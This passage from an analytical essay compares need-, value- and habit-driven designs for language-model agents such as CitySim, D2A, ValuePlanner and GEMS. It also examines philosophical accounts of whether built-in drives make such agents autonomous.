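Removing these needs made CitySim's daily activities look less human and lowered its score for reactions to events from 4.09 to 3.50 out of 5. But CitySim without needs still scored higher on daily activities than Humanoid Agents with them, so the rest of the architecture must account for much of the difference between the two systems. Removing the characters' personal descriptions harmed conversation more than removing their needs did.

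Bougie and Watanabe also compared their agents with real people, using 1,200 responses to a well-being survey in Japan. Agents with matching profiles lived through three simulated weeks and then answered the same questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect classification into five levels of well-being, CitySim scored 0.36, AgentSociety 0.28 and Humanoid Agents 0.22. A conventional statistical model, trained on activities and locations from the survey data, scored 0.45. CitySim's simulated needs may have helped it outperform the other two simulations, but it still predicted people's well-being less well than the statistical model, which didn't simulate needs or feelings.

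Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, give their agents a more explicit route from need to action. The team overlaps with AgentSociety's. Hunger and fatigue grow by themselves and shrink when the agent acts on them:

need now = min(maximum, earlier need + natural increase − amount satisfied)

A high number here means a strong need, the reverse of CitySim's scale. Yan and colleagues take the rule from Hull's theory of drives. They don't apply it to the needs for safety or company, which they argue depend on how a person sees events. For those needs, the model estimates the effect of each event. A rebuff from friends, for instance, can raise the need for company at once, regardless of how much time has passed.

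The model then lists actions that might meet the strongest need and rates each one from 0 to 1 on how much the agent likes the idea, how far other people would approve, and how easily the agent could do it. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. In an example from one of the prompts, a hungry agent rates cooking at home 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, ordering a delivery 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and going to a restaurant 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. With equal weights the averages are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.60, so it cooks. If ease counted for 80% of the total and the other two for 10% each, the same hungry agent would order a delivery, which would score 0.83 to cooking's 0.73.

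Yan and colleagues tested the needs against the recorded movements of 159 people in Beijing over seven days, which avoids relying on another language model's opinion. Removing the motivation module raised the error in the radius of gyration, which measures how widely a person's movements spread around their centre, from 0.023 to 0.371. It also raised the error in the number of places visited in a day from 0.038 to 0.433.

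These are large effects, but they show how much this particular system depends on its motivation module. They don't show that realistic movement requires one. Act2Loc, a conventional generator of travel patterns, had an error of 0.024 for the radius, practically the same as the full system. The needs made a clearer difference to the sequence of things that agents intended to do, where the full system's error was 0.094, against 0.391 for Act2Loc and 0.392 for the version without motivation. (The paper's abstract says that removing a module multiplies errors by 1.5 to 3.2. The figures for motivation imply anything from about 2 to 16.)

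In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave two sets of agents the same level of social need but removed the action-planning module from one set. Social visits made up 15.4% of trips in the real data, 12.3% among agents with planning and 23.3% among those without it, who typically travelled farther for them. An unmet need for company evidently led the agents to travel, but those without a step that weighs a visit against a phone call went out too often.

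Other simulations don't use stored levels. *POSIM* (2026), a simulator of public opinion on social media, has a list of possible motives for each type of user. At each step the model picks motives from the list and labels each one from "very low" to "very high", based on what the agent believes and what it has just seen. The formula doesn't include the previous step's motives, so a desire can persist only through the beliefs behind it and can't build up through neglect as hunger does. The *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (2025), from Tianjin University, starts with emotion. An agent's emotional state feeds into its desires, which become objectives that lead to decisions and actions. Emotion therefore helps determine what the agent wants, whereas in Humanoid Agents a mood was one more reason to change a plan.

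### Values in place of hunger

The most direct challenge to needs-driven design comes from *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that signals such as hunger are "primarily reactive" because they start to matter only when something is lacking. The paper adds that these signals cannot settle conflicts between longer-term aims such as achievement and pleasure. Yizhou Wang, who co-wrote it, also worked on D2A, so the criticism comes partly from within this line of work.

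Chen, Zhangshiyin and Song (2024) separated values from needs a little earlier, in *Towards Humanoid*. An agent's values supplied its long-term goals, while a separate module adjusted individual actions to its basic needs. They tested this design in a world with one protagonist and a supporting cast whose behaviour they had fixed in advance.

Zhang and colleagues go further with their ValuePlanner system. It draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts human motives into ten kinds and describes how they support or oppose one another. They reduced the ten to seven for a character who lives alone in a house. They dropped power, tradition and universalism because the character has no society to apply them to, and split security into one value for the body and one for the home. The other five are hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after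 things) and enrichment.

A character's personality is a set of seven weights that stay fixed. The value of a day is the sum, over every action, of what the action contributes to each value multiplied by its weight:

value gain = sum over actions and values of weight × contribution

Suppose that cleaning the kitchen contributes 5 to stewardship and playing a game contributes 6 to hedonism. A character with weights of 0.6 for stewardship and 0.2 for hedonism gets 3.0 from cleaning and 1.2 from the game. If the weights are swapped, cleaning is worth 1.0 and the game 3.6, so the character has little interest in the dirty kitchen. These scores don't depend on any need running low.

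A D2A agent aims only to close gaps, so it has nothing further to achieve once it is fed, rested and in company. A ValuePlanner character can always add to its total, but it could do so by repeating one action, such as wiping the same table. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the evaluator give less credit for repeating similar actions.

The language model generates a list of states to bring about, such as a filled cup or a tidy shelf. A second prompt has it criticise the list and look for one that would yield more value, for up to four rounds. A conventional planning program then works out the individual movements or proves that the state can't be reached. After each success the model reviews the rest of the list, so a character already standing at the fridge can fetch the milk it will need later.

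Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with D2A and three general-purpose methods in ten household scenarios, one for each combination of five personalities and two starting conditions. The general-purpose methods included Reflexion, in which the model comments on its own failures in words, and Plan-and-Solve, in which it writes a whole plan before acting.

| Method | Value gain (standard deviation) | Match between behaviour and assigned weights | Different types of action |
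|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 (3.03) | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 (5.09) | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 (5.69) | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 (4.88) | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 (7.15) | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained over 40% more value than D2A and did a wider range of activities. But without its rounds of criticism, its value gain was 12.42, half a point above D2A, a difference well within the spread of the results. Nearly all of its lead therefore came from checking plans before carrying them out. D2A has no such critic but could presumably be given one without changing what the agent desires.

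Another reason this experiment doesn't settle the dispute between values and needs is that Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same descriptions of the seven values, to make the comparison fair. The D2A in the table was therefore pursuing values too, with a weaker method of planning. A test of their argument would have kept the planner the same and changed the motives.

As with D2A's dissatisfaction, the top-ranked system was built to maximise the score used to rank it. Zhang and colleagues checked that score by asking thirteen people to compare pairs of days, and the participants' preferences correlated strongly with the scoring model's. This makes the value gain more credible as a description of what the characters achieved, though people told to judge by seven values will naturally favour an agent that pursues them.

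The claim that hunger-like signals can't settle conflicts also seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is hungry in a messy room and must decide which to deal with first. D2A's measure can settle this, since a gap of 5 for food outweighs a gap of 2 for cleanliness. The comparison is crude because every desire has the same weight, but weights would be easy to add. ValuePlanner itself still tracks energy and satiety, and when the researchers started an ambitious character off exhausted, it slept before pursuing any achievement. Their argument is stronger for what happens once the character has slept and eaten, when a purely homeostatic agent would have no needs left to satisfy.

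### Needs for a conversation

Chatbots have no bodily needs such as hunger, so it is unclear what their drive variables would measure. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose needs that arise in dialogue: competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy (staying within acceptable bounds), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. A user who arrives in distress increases the agent's unmet need for nurturing, and an ambiguous request increases its unmet need to reduce uncertainty.

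The proposal belongs to a line of work older than language models. It began with PSI, a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which unmet needs produce urges that affect both what an agent pursues and how it thinks. Joscha Bach developed the theory into a software architecture, MicroPsi. OpenPsi, which Goertzel also worked on, is a later computational model in the same tradition. Mikeda and Goertzel keep its general scheme but replace the bodily needs.

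They calculate the strength of each urge as follows:

urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

Here φ is a curve that stays low for small gaps and climbs steeply for larger ones. (Mikeda and Goertzel call the quantity subtracted from the target a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is the current level.) They don't specify the exact curve. With one common choice, an S-shaped curve centred on a gap of 3, a gap of 1 gives an urge of 0.12 and a gap of 5 gives 0.88, if importance is 1. Five gaps of 1 then add up to 0.60, less than the 0.88 from a single gap of 5. D2A would score both situations as 5. The curve is closer to ordinary experience, in which several slight discomforts are easier to ignore than severe hunger.

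The needs also set six "modulators", including arousal, focus and the level of detail at which the agent works. These change how the agent thinks but not its goal. In Mikeda and Goertzel's example, a distressed student opens a session with a meditation companion. The companion's needs for nurturing, affinity and competence rise, and the modulators shift towards high arousal and close attention to the student. The program then lists possible acts, such as empathising, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent. A fast process favours the act that meets the most urgent need, a slow one weighs the acts against all the goals, and the system blends the two. It chooses empathy followed by a breathing exercise. If the student responds well, the program strengthens the link between that act and similar situations.

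The last step resembles the learning that Hull's theory includes and Humanoid Agents left out. The option to say nothing is also unusual, because most chatbots reply to every message.

Mikeda and Goertzel object that D2A's desires "remain text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits". This seems inconsistent with D2A's design, which stores a value and a target for each desire and carries the values from one step to the next. They are right that the model receives the numbers only as text, but their own architecture would also use a language model to help generate candidate acts. They also object that D2A has no modulators and doesn't learn from the results of its actions, and these are real differences between the two designs.

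No experiments have tested the proposal. Mikeda and Goertzel describe it as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system, and they only loosely specify several parts, including how the program would generate candidate acts. It is therefore unknown whether a chatbot with a need for affinity would behave differently from one with a paragraph about warmth in its prompt.

### Habits alongside goals

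People also do many things that serve no need they could name, such as checking a phone as they walk past it. Bao, Yang and colleagues argue in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (September 2026) that designs like D2A overlook this behavior because every action in them aims at some outcome. Their system, GEMS, has two controllers and an arbiter that chooses between them.

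The habit controller draws on 571 everyday habits that Bao and colleagues collected from psychological studies and datasets. Each habit pairs an action with a cue, which may be an object, an event or a state of mind. The model gives each character a selection that suits its personality and assigns each habit a strength between 0 and 1. When the current situation resembles a cue closely enough, the program proposes the habitual action. The goal controller works more like D2A. It proposes actions, predicts their consequences and rates how well each would serve the current goal.

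The arbiter then computes an overall drive for each action:

drive = *w* × value for the goal + (1 − *w*) × strength of habit

The weight *w* is the character's general leaning towards goals, reduced by stress, depletion and mental load. Suppose a character cooking dinner has a leaning of 0.7. Chopping the vegetables has a goal value of 0.8 and a habit strength of 0, while checking the phone has a goal value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.9. If the character is calm, *w* is 0.7, and the character chops because chopping scores 0.56 and the phone scores 0.41. If stress reduces *w* by a fifth, to 0.56, the character checks the phone because it now scores 0.51 and chopping scores 0.45.

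In D2A, an internal number helps determine what the agent wants. In Bao and colleagues' design, the internal numbers change how much the agent's wants affect its actions, so the stressed character reaches for the phone without wanting anything on it. When a character started out stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded, the share of habitual actions rose from about 41% to 53%. With the adjustment for psychological state switched off, the share rose only from 35.8% to 36.6%.

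Bao and colleagues compared GEMS with five earlier systems on 30 household goals, such as preparing dinner, with five runs of each. ChatGPT scored the behaviour out of 100 for naturalness, coherence and fit with the character's personality. GEMS averaged 88.21 and D2A 72.02. The gap was wider on naturalness alone, at 90.31 against 63.74. Bao and colleagues also gave ACTOR, another of the earlier systems, the same store of habits as GEMS. This raised its average by only about two points, to 72.30, so a list of habits does little for an agent that has no good way of deciding when to act on them.

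The comparison puts D2A at a disadvantage, because Wang, Chen and colleagues built it to find its own activities and here it had to carry out activities chosen for it. In a blind study with 94 participants, people chose GEMS more often than a version that had only the goal controller. When they compared GEMS with records of real human behaviour, they chose GEMS as the more human-like 43.4% of the time from descriptions and 46.3% from animations, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

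Bao and colleagues allow for an agent that sets its own goals, but in most of their work the goal came from outside. For instance, the researchers asked a GEMS character to make dinner. The character may stop chopping to look at its phone without being asked to at that moment, but no need or desire prompts it to do so.

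## The view that goals arising from built-in motives are the agent's own

The GEMS character who checks a phone while cooking has a cue and an action, but no motive. Defenders of built-in drives think the motive matters, because goals that arise from an agent's own needs are the agent's own, even if a designer chose those needs. The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno stated this view formally in the 1990s, and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi developed a stricter version.

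### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, objected that researchers often used "agent" and "autonomous agent" as if they meant the same thing. They separated the two with definitions that add one ingredient at a time:

object = features + possible actions

agent = object + at least one goal

autonomous agent = agent + at least one motivation

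Luck and d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to bring about in the world. The agent doesn't have to store the goal anywhere, and the goal can be somebody else's. They count an unused coffee cup as an object, but once someone fills it with coffee they count it as an agent, because it serves that person's goal of storing the coffee. They use "agent" to mean someone or something that acts for another, as an estate agent does, so calling the cup an agent doesn't imply that it wants anything.

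A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals, and that affects how it pursues them. Greed, for example, can give someone a reason to bring about a particular state of the world, such as a robbed bank, though greed itself doesn't describe any such state.

Luck and d'Inverno also describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally, achievement leads it to fit tyres to cars. When its power runs low, hunger can replace that goal with recharging, and when it is about to overheat, self-preservation can make it pause. They call this robot autonomous because its goals "are not imposed, but are generated in response to its environment". John Lin's afternoon at the pharmacy is similar, except that his work involves customers instead of tyres.

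The 1995 paper did not explain how a motivation produces a goal. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) addresses this by giving each motivation a kind, a strength and a marker for whether the strength is fixed or variable. John's need for rest at three o'clock, when his energy is 2 out of 10, could be written as (rest, 8, variable). A motivation can take effect when its strength passes a threshold, as in Humanoid Agents, or the strongest motivation can direct the agent. The agent then searches its known goals and picks the set that would best satisfy its motivations.

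This model therefore "generates" a goal by retrieving one from a list. Humanoid Agents is more open-ended, since its language model can suggest a nap without anyone having listed it first.

### Where a chain of borrowed goals begins

If an agent is something that serves a goal, that goal needs a source. A coffee cup gets its goal from the person drinking from it. That person may be staying awake to finish a report for an employer, who wants it for a client. If every goal came from someone else, the chain would have no beginning, so Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate goals themselves. The source of those goals can't be a further goal, because that goal would need a source too. In their theory, the source is a motivation, which doesn't derive from any goal.

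The argument is sound, provided that goals aren't passed around in a circle. But it shows only that some agent starts each chain, not that John Lin is such an agent. His goal of napping might begin with his energy number, or just as well with Wang, Chiu and Chiu, who created the number to make their characters believable. Luck and d'Inverno themselves describe ordinary programs as agents that serve goals, and programmers as the autonomous agents who can change those goals.

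A defender therefore needs a separate reason for tracing the goal back to John and no further, and the best one in these papers is about explanation. Luck and d'Inverno point out that when the external situation stays the same and the response changes, the cause must be in the agent's internal state. Suppose John has the same shop, plan and kind of customers at ten in the morning and at three in the afternoon, but he works at ten and sleeps at three. The only relevant difference is his energy. The designers gave him a need for rest, but they never had the goal that he nap that afternoon, so he can't have adopted it from them.

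John can still be the designers' agent, as the cup is the drinker's, because his naps serve their wish for a believable simulation. Luck and d'Inverno allow an agent to be autonomous and also serve someone else's goal. In a deliberately far-fetched example, Anne incapacitates Bill and puts him by the door to keep out the draught. Bill then serves Anne's goal without having adopted it, but he is still an autonomous agent. On this view, the benefit to researchers from John's nap is no reason to deny that the goal was his.

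### Castelfranchi's stricter conditions

Luck and d'Inverno's definition requires only that an agent have at least one motivation. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and something else, such as its physical surroundings or another agent. An agent can be autonomous from one and not the other.

In *Autonomy for AGI*, Castelfranchi (2012) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy from other agents. An agent with only executive autonomy carries out orders in pursuit of somebody else's goal, with some freedom over the timing and the means. Motivational autonomy requires the agent to have goals of its own.

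In the lecture slides *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems* (2018), the computer scientist Andrea Omicini lists Castelfranchi's conditions for full social autonomy. The agent must have goals that don't derive from anyone else's will, and it must be able to decide between conflicting goals. It can take on other agents' goals, but only by choice, and only if it sees this as a way to achieve some of its own. Others can change its goals only by changing its beliefs, and the agent also controls what it believes.

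Castelfranchi calls this arrangement a double filter. A neighbour who wants John's help moving a heavy table has to convince him that helping is worth his while. A threat or a promise could give John a reason to help, but it couldn't make him believe that the table is light.

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, denies that the 1995 condition, under which an agent helps only when this serves its own goals, makes the agent selfish. He says that an agent may adopt another's goal as part of an exchange, to serve a goal they share, or occasionally out of altruism, with no further advantage in view. The altruistic case loosens the condition, unless wanting another person to do well counts as one of the agent's own goals.

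The same slides list engineered motives alongside evolved ones among the goals an agent can start with. This gives some support to treating a drive variable as a legitimate starting point. However, the list also includes goals written in from outside, which Castelfranchi says involve no real choice. It therefore covers where goals can come from, but not which of them make an agent autonomous.

### An assistant, Humanoid Agents and D2A

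Suppose a user asks a software assistant to book a table for four on Friday. The assistant may choose the restaurant, the time and the booking site, so it has executive autonomy, but the goal of having dinner on Friday came from the user. Luck and d'Inverno would call the assistant an agent, but not an autonomous one unless it has motivations.

| Condition | Assistant | Humanoid Agents | D2A |
|---|---|---|---|
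| Has a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has motivations | None needed for the errand | Five needs | Eleven desires |
| Goals arise from its motivations | No | Only when a need, or a mood, changes the plan | Yes, for every activity |
| Decides between conflicting goals | Only on the user's behalf | The model keeps or changes the plan | The model compares three activities |
| Takes on requests only when they serve its own goals | No | No such rule | Implied by its rule for choosing, but untested |
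| Nobody can set its goals directly | No | No | No |

Humanoid Agents satisfies Luck and d'Inverno's definition more easily than it should. John's needs only interrupt his plan, but the definition requires just that an agent have at least one motivation, and doesn't specify how many of its goals must come from its motivations. Luck and d'Inverno also hold that autonomy has no degrees, so a character whose single drive made it nap once a week would be as autonomous as one whose every activity came from its needs.

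D2A is a better fit, because it chooses activities much as Luck and d'Inverno's agents choose goals, by their effect on its motivations.

The difference between the systems is clearest when someone makes a request. Luck and d'Inverno hold that an autonomous agent adopts goals voluntarily, so that if Anne asks Bill to help her move a table, Bill may refuse. Their formal rule can be written like this:

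adopt the request only if no other set of known goals would do more for the agent's motivations

Suppose again that John runs on D2A, with the same gaps of 5 points for food and 3 for company. His neighbour asks him to help move a table, which would reduce the company gap by 2. Lunch would close the food gap, reducing his dissatisfaction by 5, so if he can do only one thing at a time, he refuses to help and eats. After lunch, only the company gap remains. A second lunch wouldn't reduce his dissatisfaction, so if the neighbour asks again, he agrees.

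This is a refusal in the sense that Luck and d'Inverno require, because John answers the same request differently when his own state is different. But it is only an implication of D2A's rule, since Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the system on daily activities, not requests. Bao and colleagues gave the system household goals, which suggests that a researcher can set its goals without going through its desires.

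Humanoid Agents has no rule that compares a request with the character's needs. If John's wife Mei asked him to keep the shop open late, the model could write a reply in which he said he was too tired, or one in which he agreed, however low his energy was. Agreement may be more likely. In Smallville, which had no drive variables, Park and colleagues noticed that Isabella rarely turned down other characters' ideas for her party, even when they didn't suit her. They suspected that the model's training to follow instructions had made the characters too cooperative.

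Agreeing to things doesn't by itself show that an agent lacks autonomy. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe allow an autonomous agent to hand its decisions over to an expert if this is in its own interest. They also hold that depending on others doesn't make an agent less autonomous, so John doesn't lose his autonomy by needing a neighbour for company. When he agrees to something, his autonomy depends on whether his motives could have led him to refuse.

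Assistants also refuse some requests, usually because their developers trained them to. Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead to goals, so a trained aversion to harmful requests might qualify. If it does, their distinction between an assistant and an agent with drives doesn't depend on stored numbers for hunger or company.

None of the three cases meets Castelfranchi's condition that nobody can set the agent's goals directly. John could refuse his neighbour but not a researcher who rewrote his plan, raised his energy to 10 or added a false memory to his memory stream. A defender could reply that these are changes to John, not requests, just as brain surgery is not a request. This is reasonable, but it means such agents are at most autonomous from one another, not from the people who run the simulation.

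### Control from outside and control by design

In a short later paper, *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and d'Inverno make two claims about control that seem to conflict. They write that on the strict view it is "by definition impossible to control autonomy externally", but add that designers can give agents motivations that "constrain and guide" what they do, so that the control is inside the agent.

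The claims are consistent if controlling an agent means giving it a goal. An autonomous agent treats an order as a request, and its own motivations determine whether it complies. The designer decided what would matter to the agent but left individual decisions to it. Similarly, parents who raise a child to care about honesty influence what the child will do without dictating what the child says each day.

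If control means determining what the agent will do, the claims are much harder to reconcile. A designer who wants John's shop to close for a siesta does not need to order him to sleep. His energy settings already make him tired at about one o'clock, and the model will probably suggest a rest soon afterwards. In Luck and d'Inverno's formal model, the designer can have even more control, because someone also has to supply the store of goals and the function that scores them. Anyone who knew both, along with the agent's motivations and current goals, could work out which goal it would pick next.

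The phrase "by definition" also makes the first claim weaker than it sounds. If someone forced a goal on an agent, Luck and d'Inverno could say that the agent hadn't adopted it autonomously, but the definition wouldn't stop anyone from forcing it. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe suggest that users might one day steer autonomous agents through some equivalent of drugs or hypnosis. Wang, Chiu and Chiu did something similar when they started a character's day with a need at zero.

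The two claims can both be true, but only if "the agent's own goal" means a goal that the agent's motives produced, whether or not someone else arranged for the agent to have it. Luck and d'Inverno seem comfortable with this. They wanted flexible and robust software, and they remark that it matters little what we call autonomy so long as it provides those qualities. The definition matters much more to someone who wants to know whether the nap was John's own idea.

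### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room is at 18, although nobody asked it to at that moment. If a stored number and a threshold are enough to make John autonomous, the thermostat seems to be autonomous too.

Luck and d'Inverno don't discuss thermostats, but their definitions suggest that a thermostat is an agent without motivation. It is an agent, like the coffee cup, because it has a goal, a room at 20 degrees, and they allow a goal to be implicit in the hardware. It has no motivation because they hold that a motivation can't be described as a state of affairs, and a room at 20 degrees is one. The thermostat serves the goal of whoever turned the dial.

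This answer also excludes their own robot, because they define its hunger as maintaining power levels and its achievement as fitting tyres to cars, which are both states of affairs. D2A's target for food is a setting, like the thermostat's 20 degrees. If a setting is a goal, D2A's designers gave it eleven goals, and it has only executive autonomy in pursuing them. Greed fits the definition much better, since no particular sum of money would satisfy it. The values in ValuePlanner also fit much better, because a character can always achieve or enjoy more. By this standard, hunger and tiredness are among the least convincing examples of motivation, although designers use them most.

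A defender could instead say that whether something counts as a motive depends on its role rather than its content. Luck and d'Inverno cite the philosopher Aaron Sloman for this idea. A thermostat's setting leads to one action, whereas John's tiredness might lead to a nap, a coffee, closing early or nothing at all, and it has to compete with his hunger and his customers' demands.

This is a real difference, but it is one of degree. A greenhouse controller might have to keep the plants warm and the air dry without using too much electricity, and calculate whether to turn on the heater, open a vent or wait. It has several needs, several possible actions and a way of weighing them, so it seems as autonomous as the factory robot. Luck and d'Inverno might accept that, since they already count a rock as an agent when someone uses it to hammer in tent pegs. But because they don't recognise degrees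 of autonomy, they would also have to call the controller as autonomous as a person. We therefore learn little about an agent's initiative from calling it autonomous in their sense.

The roboticist Antonio Chella (2012), in *Are Disembodied Agents Really Autonomous?*, complained that designers put rules of thumb into a program, describe them as "cognitive" modules and make no real progress in understanding autonomy. He called this "wishful labeling of boxes". Renaming the thermostat's reading "discomfort" would be a good example, because the heating would come on as before. In Humanoid Agents, however, the model responds to the word "tired", so a different word could change what the agent does.

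Castelfranchi's work gives a better way to distinguish John from the thermostat. His claim that a satisfied goal leads to inaction and an unsatisfied one to action would fit both. But he also requires an agent to represent things that haven't happened yet, including the possible results of its actions. An ordinary thermostat compares the present temperature with a setting and predicts nothing. D2A meets this requirement by making predictions about candidate activities. Humanoid Agents looks ahead when it replans but doesn't compare outcomes. Some heating controls also use forecasts, so this requirement doesn't exclude every machine that regulates temperature.

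In both simulations, the anticipation comes from the language model, not the drive variable. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a text predictor joined to an engineered program. John's energy number is part of the program and works much like a thermostat, while the predictor that looks ahead has no energy level of its own. A defender can answer that the motive belongs to the whole system, just as a person's hunger needn't be located in the part of the brain that plans lunch. But then the case that John has more initiative than a thermostat depends at least as much on the model as on the built-in need.

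## The view that a hand-set drive is the designer's instruction in another form

Critics of built-in drives see the energy number as just a way for designers to put their wishes into the program. Everything Humanoid Agents does with hunger could be written as a single instruction to tell the model that a character is hungry once the character has gone long enough without food. The model works out how John Lin responds to his hunger, but people wrote the rest.

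Two separate arguments support calling a hand-set drive an instruction rather than a need. The first is that a word like "fullness" can make a counter look like an appetite. The second is that nothing that happens to John depends on whether he eats. A design could avoid either problem and still have the other.

### A counter called "fullness"

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked sloppy habits in his field that he admitted to sharing, including one he called "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a summary of the same title, defines these as names that describe what a programmer wants code to do rather than what it does. Naming a routine "understand" doesn't make it understand anything, though it may convince the programmer that it does. McDermott proposed giving the routine a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then trying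 to persuade somebody that G0034 amounts to understanding.

If we rename fullness G0034, we are left with a number that goes up and down and sometimes adds a phrase to a prompt. Social contact follows the same rules with a different rate of decline, so the arithmetic doesn't make one number hunger and the other loneliness.

The word "hungry" does matter, though. If a user edited the settings so that low fullness produced the word "bored", John would presumably look for amusement, and his fullness would keep falling because only eating raises it. Wang, Chiu and Chiu didn't try this, but it follows from how their program works, and it suggests that John's behaviour depends on the word and hardly at all on the counter behind it.

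A defender can reply, as with the thermostat, that the motive belongs to the whole system. A hormone in the blood is only a chemical, and we connect it with hunger because of what it does in the body. The counter, the word, the model and the meal together have some of the same effects. Going without food leads to a state that favours eating, and eating ends that state.

McDermott's argument puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the name, but it doesn't refute this reply. We can check how much of hunger's function the program reproduces. Hunger doesn't make John walk more slowly, and the formula that retrieves his memories has no term that favors memories of places where he found food. His hunger affects him only through a phrase in a prompt. That is a good reason not to call the counter "hunger", but a badly named mechanism could still be a source of goals, so the critics also need their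 second argument.

### What an organism has at stake

The argument about stakes comes from enactive cognitive science, which traces the mind to the way living things keep themselves in existence. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, applied it to a robot described by the researcher Domenico Parisi. The robot has one input for hunger and another for thirst, which are much like drive variables. They accept that these inputs help to produce the robot's behaviour, but they write that explaining the behaviour by the robot's desire to drink is "purely metaphorical at best and misleading at worst". In their view, a designed value system only complicates the connection between sensors and motors.

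Their reason comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared organisms with machines such as a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo still exists when it isn't running, but a living cell soon ceases to exist if it stops rebuilding its own chemistry and membrane. Froese and Ziemke call this kind of existence precarious, and it makes some events good or bad for the cell regardless of what anyone else thinks of them. A robot with a flat battery, by contrast, is still the same robot, and someone can recharge it at any later time.

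Froese and Ziemke also show how arbitrary an outside standard can be. Other researchers had imagined a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off, and had argued that it counts as cognitive as long as it does so. Froese and Ziemke add the rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed an invisible line, although the crossing would matter only to the experimenter.

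The same objection applies to John's hunger threshold of 3. If Wang, Chiu and Chiu had set it at 6, every character would have woken up hungry, because fullness starts at 5. Viewers might have found the characters less believable, but nothing about John would have made 6 the wrong number.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turned these ideas into a test. They set three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient for a minimal kind of agency:

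- **Individuality:** the system defines its own identity, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment, though not necessarily all the time.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity according to norms that come from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

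They applied the test to five cases.

| Case | Defines itself | Source of the activity | Activity meets a norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

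The verdicts concern particular interactions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent when making tea, but the tremor isn't something the person does.

Barandiaran and colleagues describe an organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also needs certain conditions in its environment, and it changes how it interacts with that environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. A bacterium fits this description because its chemistry powers its swimming, which brings it to the food that keeps the chemistry running.

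### John Lin against the three conditions

John does not meet the condition of individuality. He consists of a description, a memory stream, a plan and some numbers. These parts influence one another, as when his memories affect his plan, but none of them needs the others to exist. Someone could delete his energy number without harming the rest, and all of his files would survive for years on a disk with nothing running. The language model produces most of his behaviour, but it does the same for every other character, so whoever describes the program decides whether the model is part of John. Barandiaran and colleagues don't accept an identity that depends on an observer, because the observer's own identity would then need explaining, and so on without end.

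The second condition is harder to apply, and Barandiaran and colleagues had trouble stating it. They couldn't define the source of an action by who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird leaves most of that to the wind. Nor could they rely on statistical measures of influence, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move through the air in nearly the same way. They settled on a weaker idea, which in simplified form is:

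change in system = *F*(system, environment)

change in environment = *G*(system, environment)

change in *p* = *H*(system), for a limited time

Here *p* is one of the conditions that shape the other two equations. The first two lines are symmetrical because the system and the environment affect each other. The third isn't, because typically only the system changes the terms of the interaction. The diver's leg muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity can then cause the fall.

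John's nap seems to fit the third line. His energy falls, he leaves the counter, and for the next hour his customers can't add anything to his memory stream. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require the system to act as a whole. They argue that a part which applies a fixed norm, whatever state the rest is in, acts as an external constraint even though it is inside the system. The rule that compares John's energy with 3 is such a part. They also admit that the modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so I would call John's result on asymmetry undecided.

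John clearly fails on normativity. A character who never ate would take 25 waking hours, on average, to go from a fullness of 5 to zero, and would have about a three-in-ten chance of getting there within one simulated day. At zero, the prompt describes him as "extremely hungry", and the number can't fall any further. John still serves customers and chats to his son, and the program runs exactly as it did when he was full. Even the rats in Hull's theory grow weak if they go long enough without food. Some other language-model worlds remove characters who starve, but the designer has to write the rule that removes them.

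Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system isn't a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimising a fixed function. That would exclude D2A too, because its dissatisfaction score is a fixed function that Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote.

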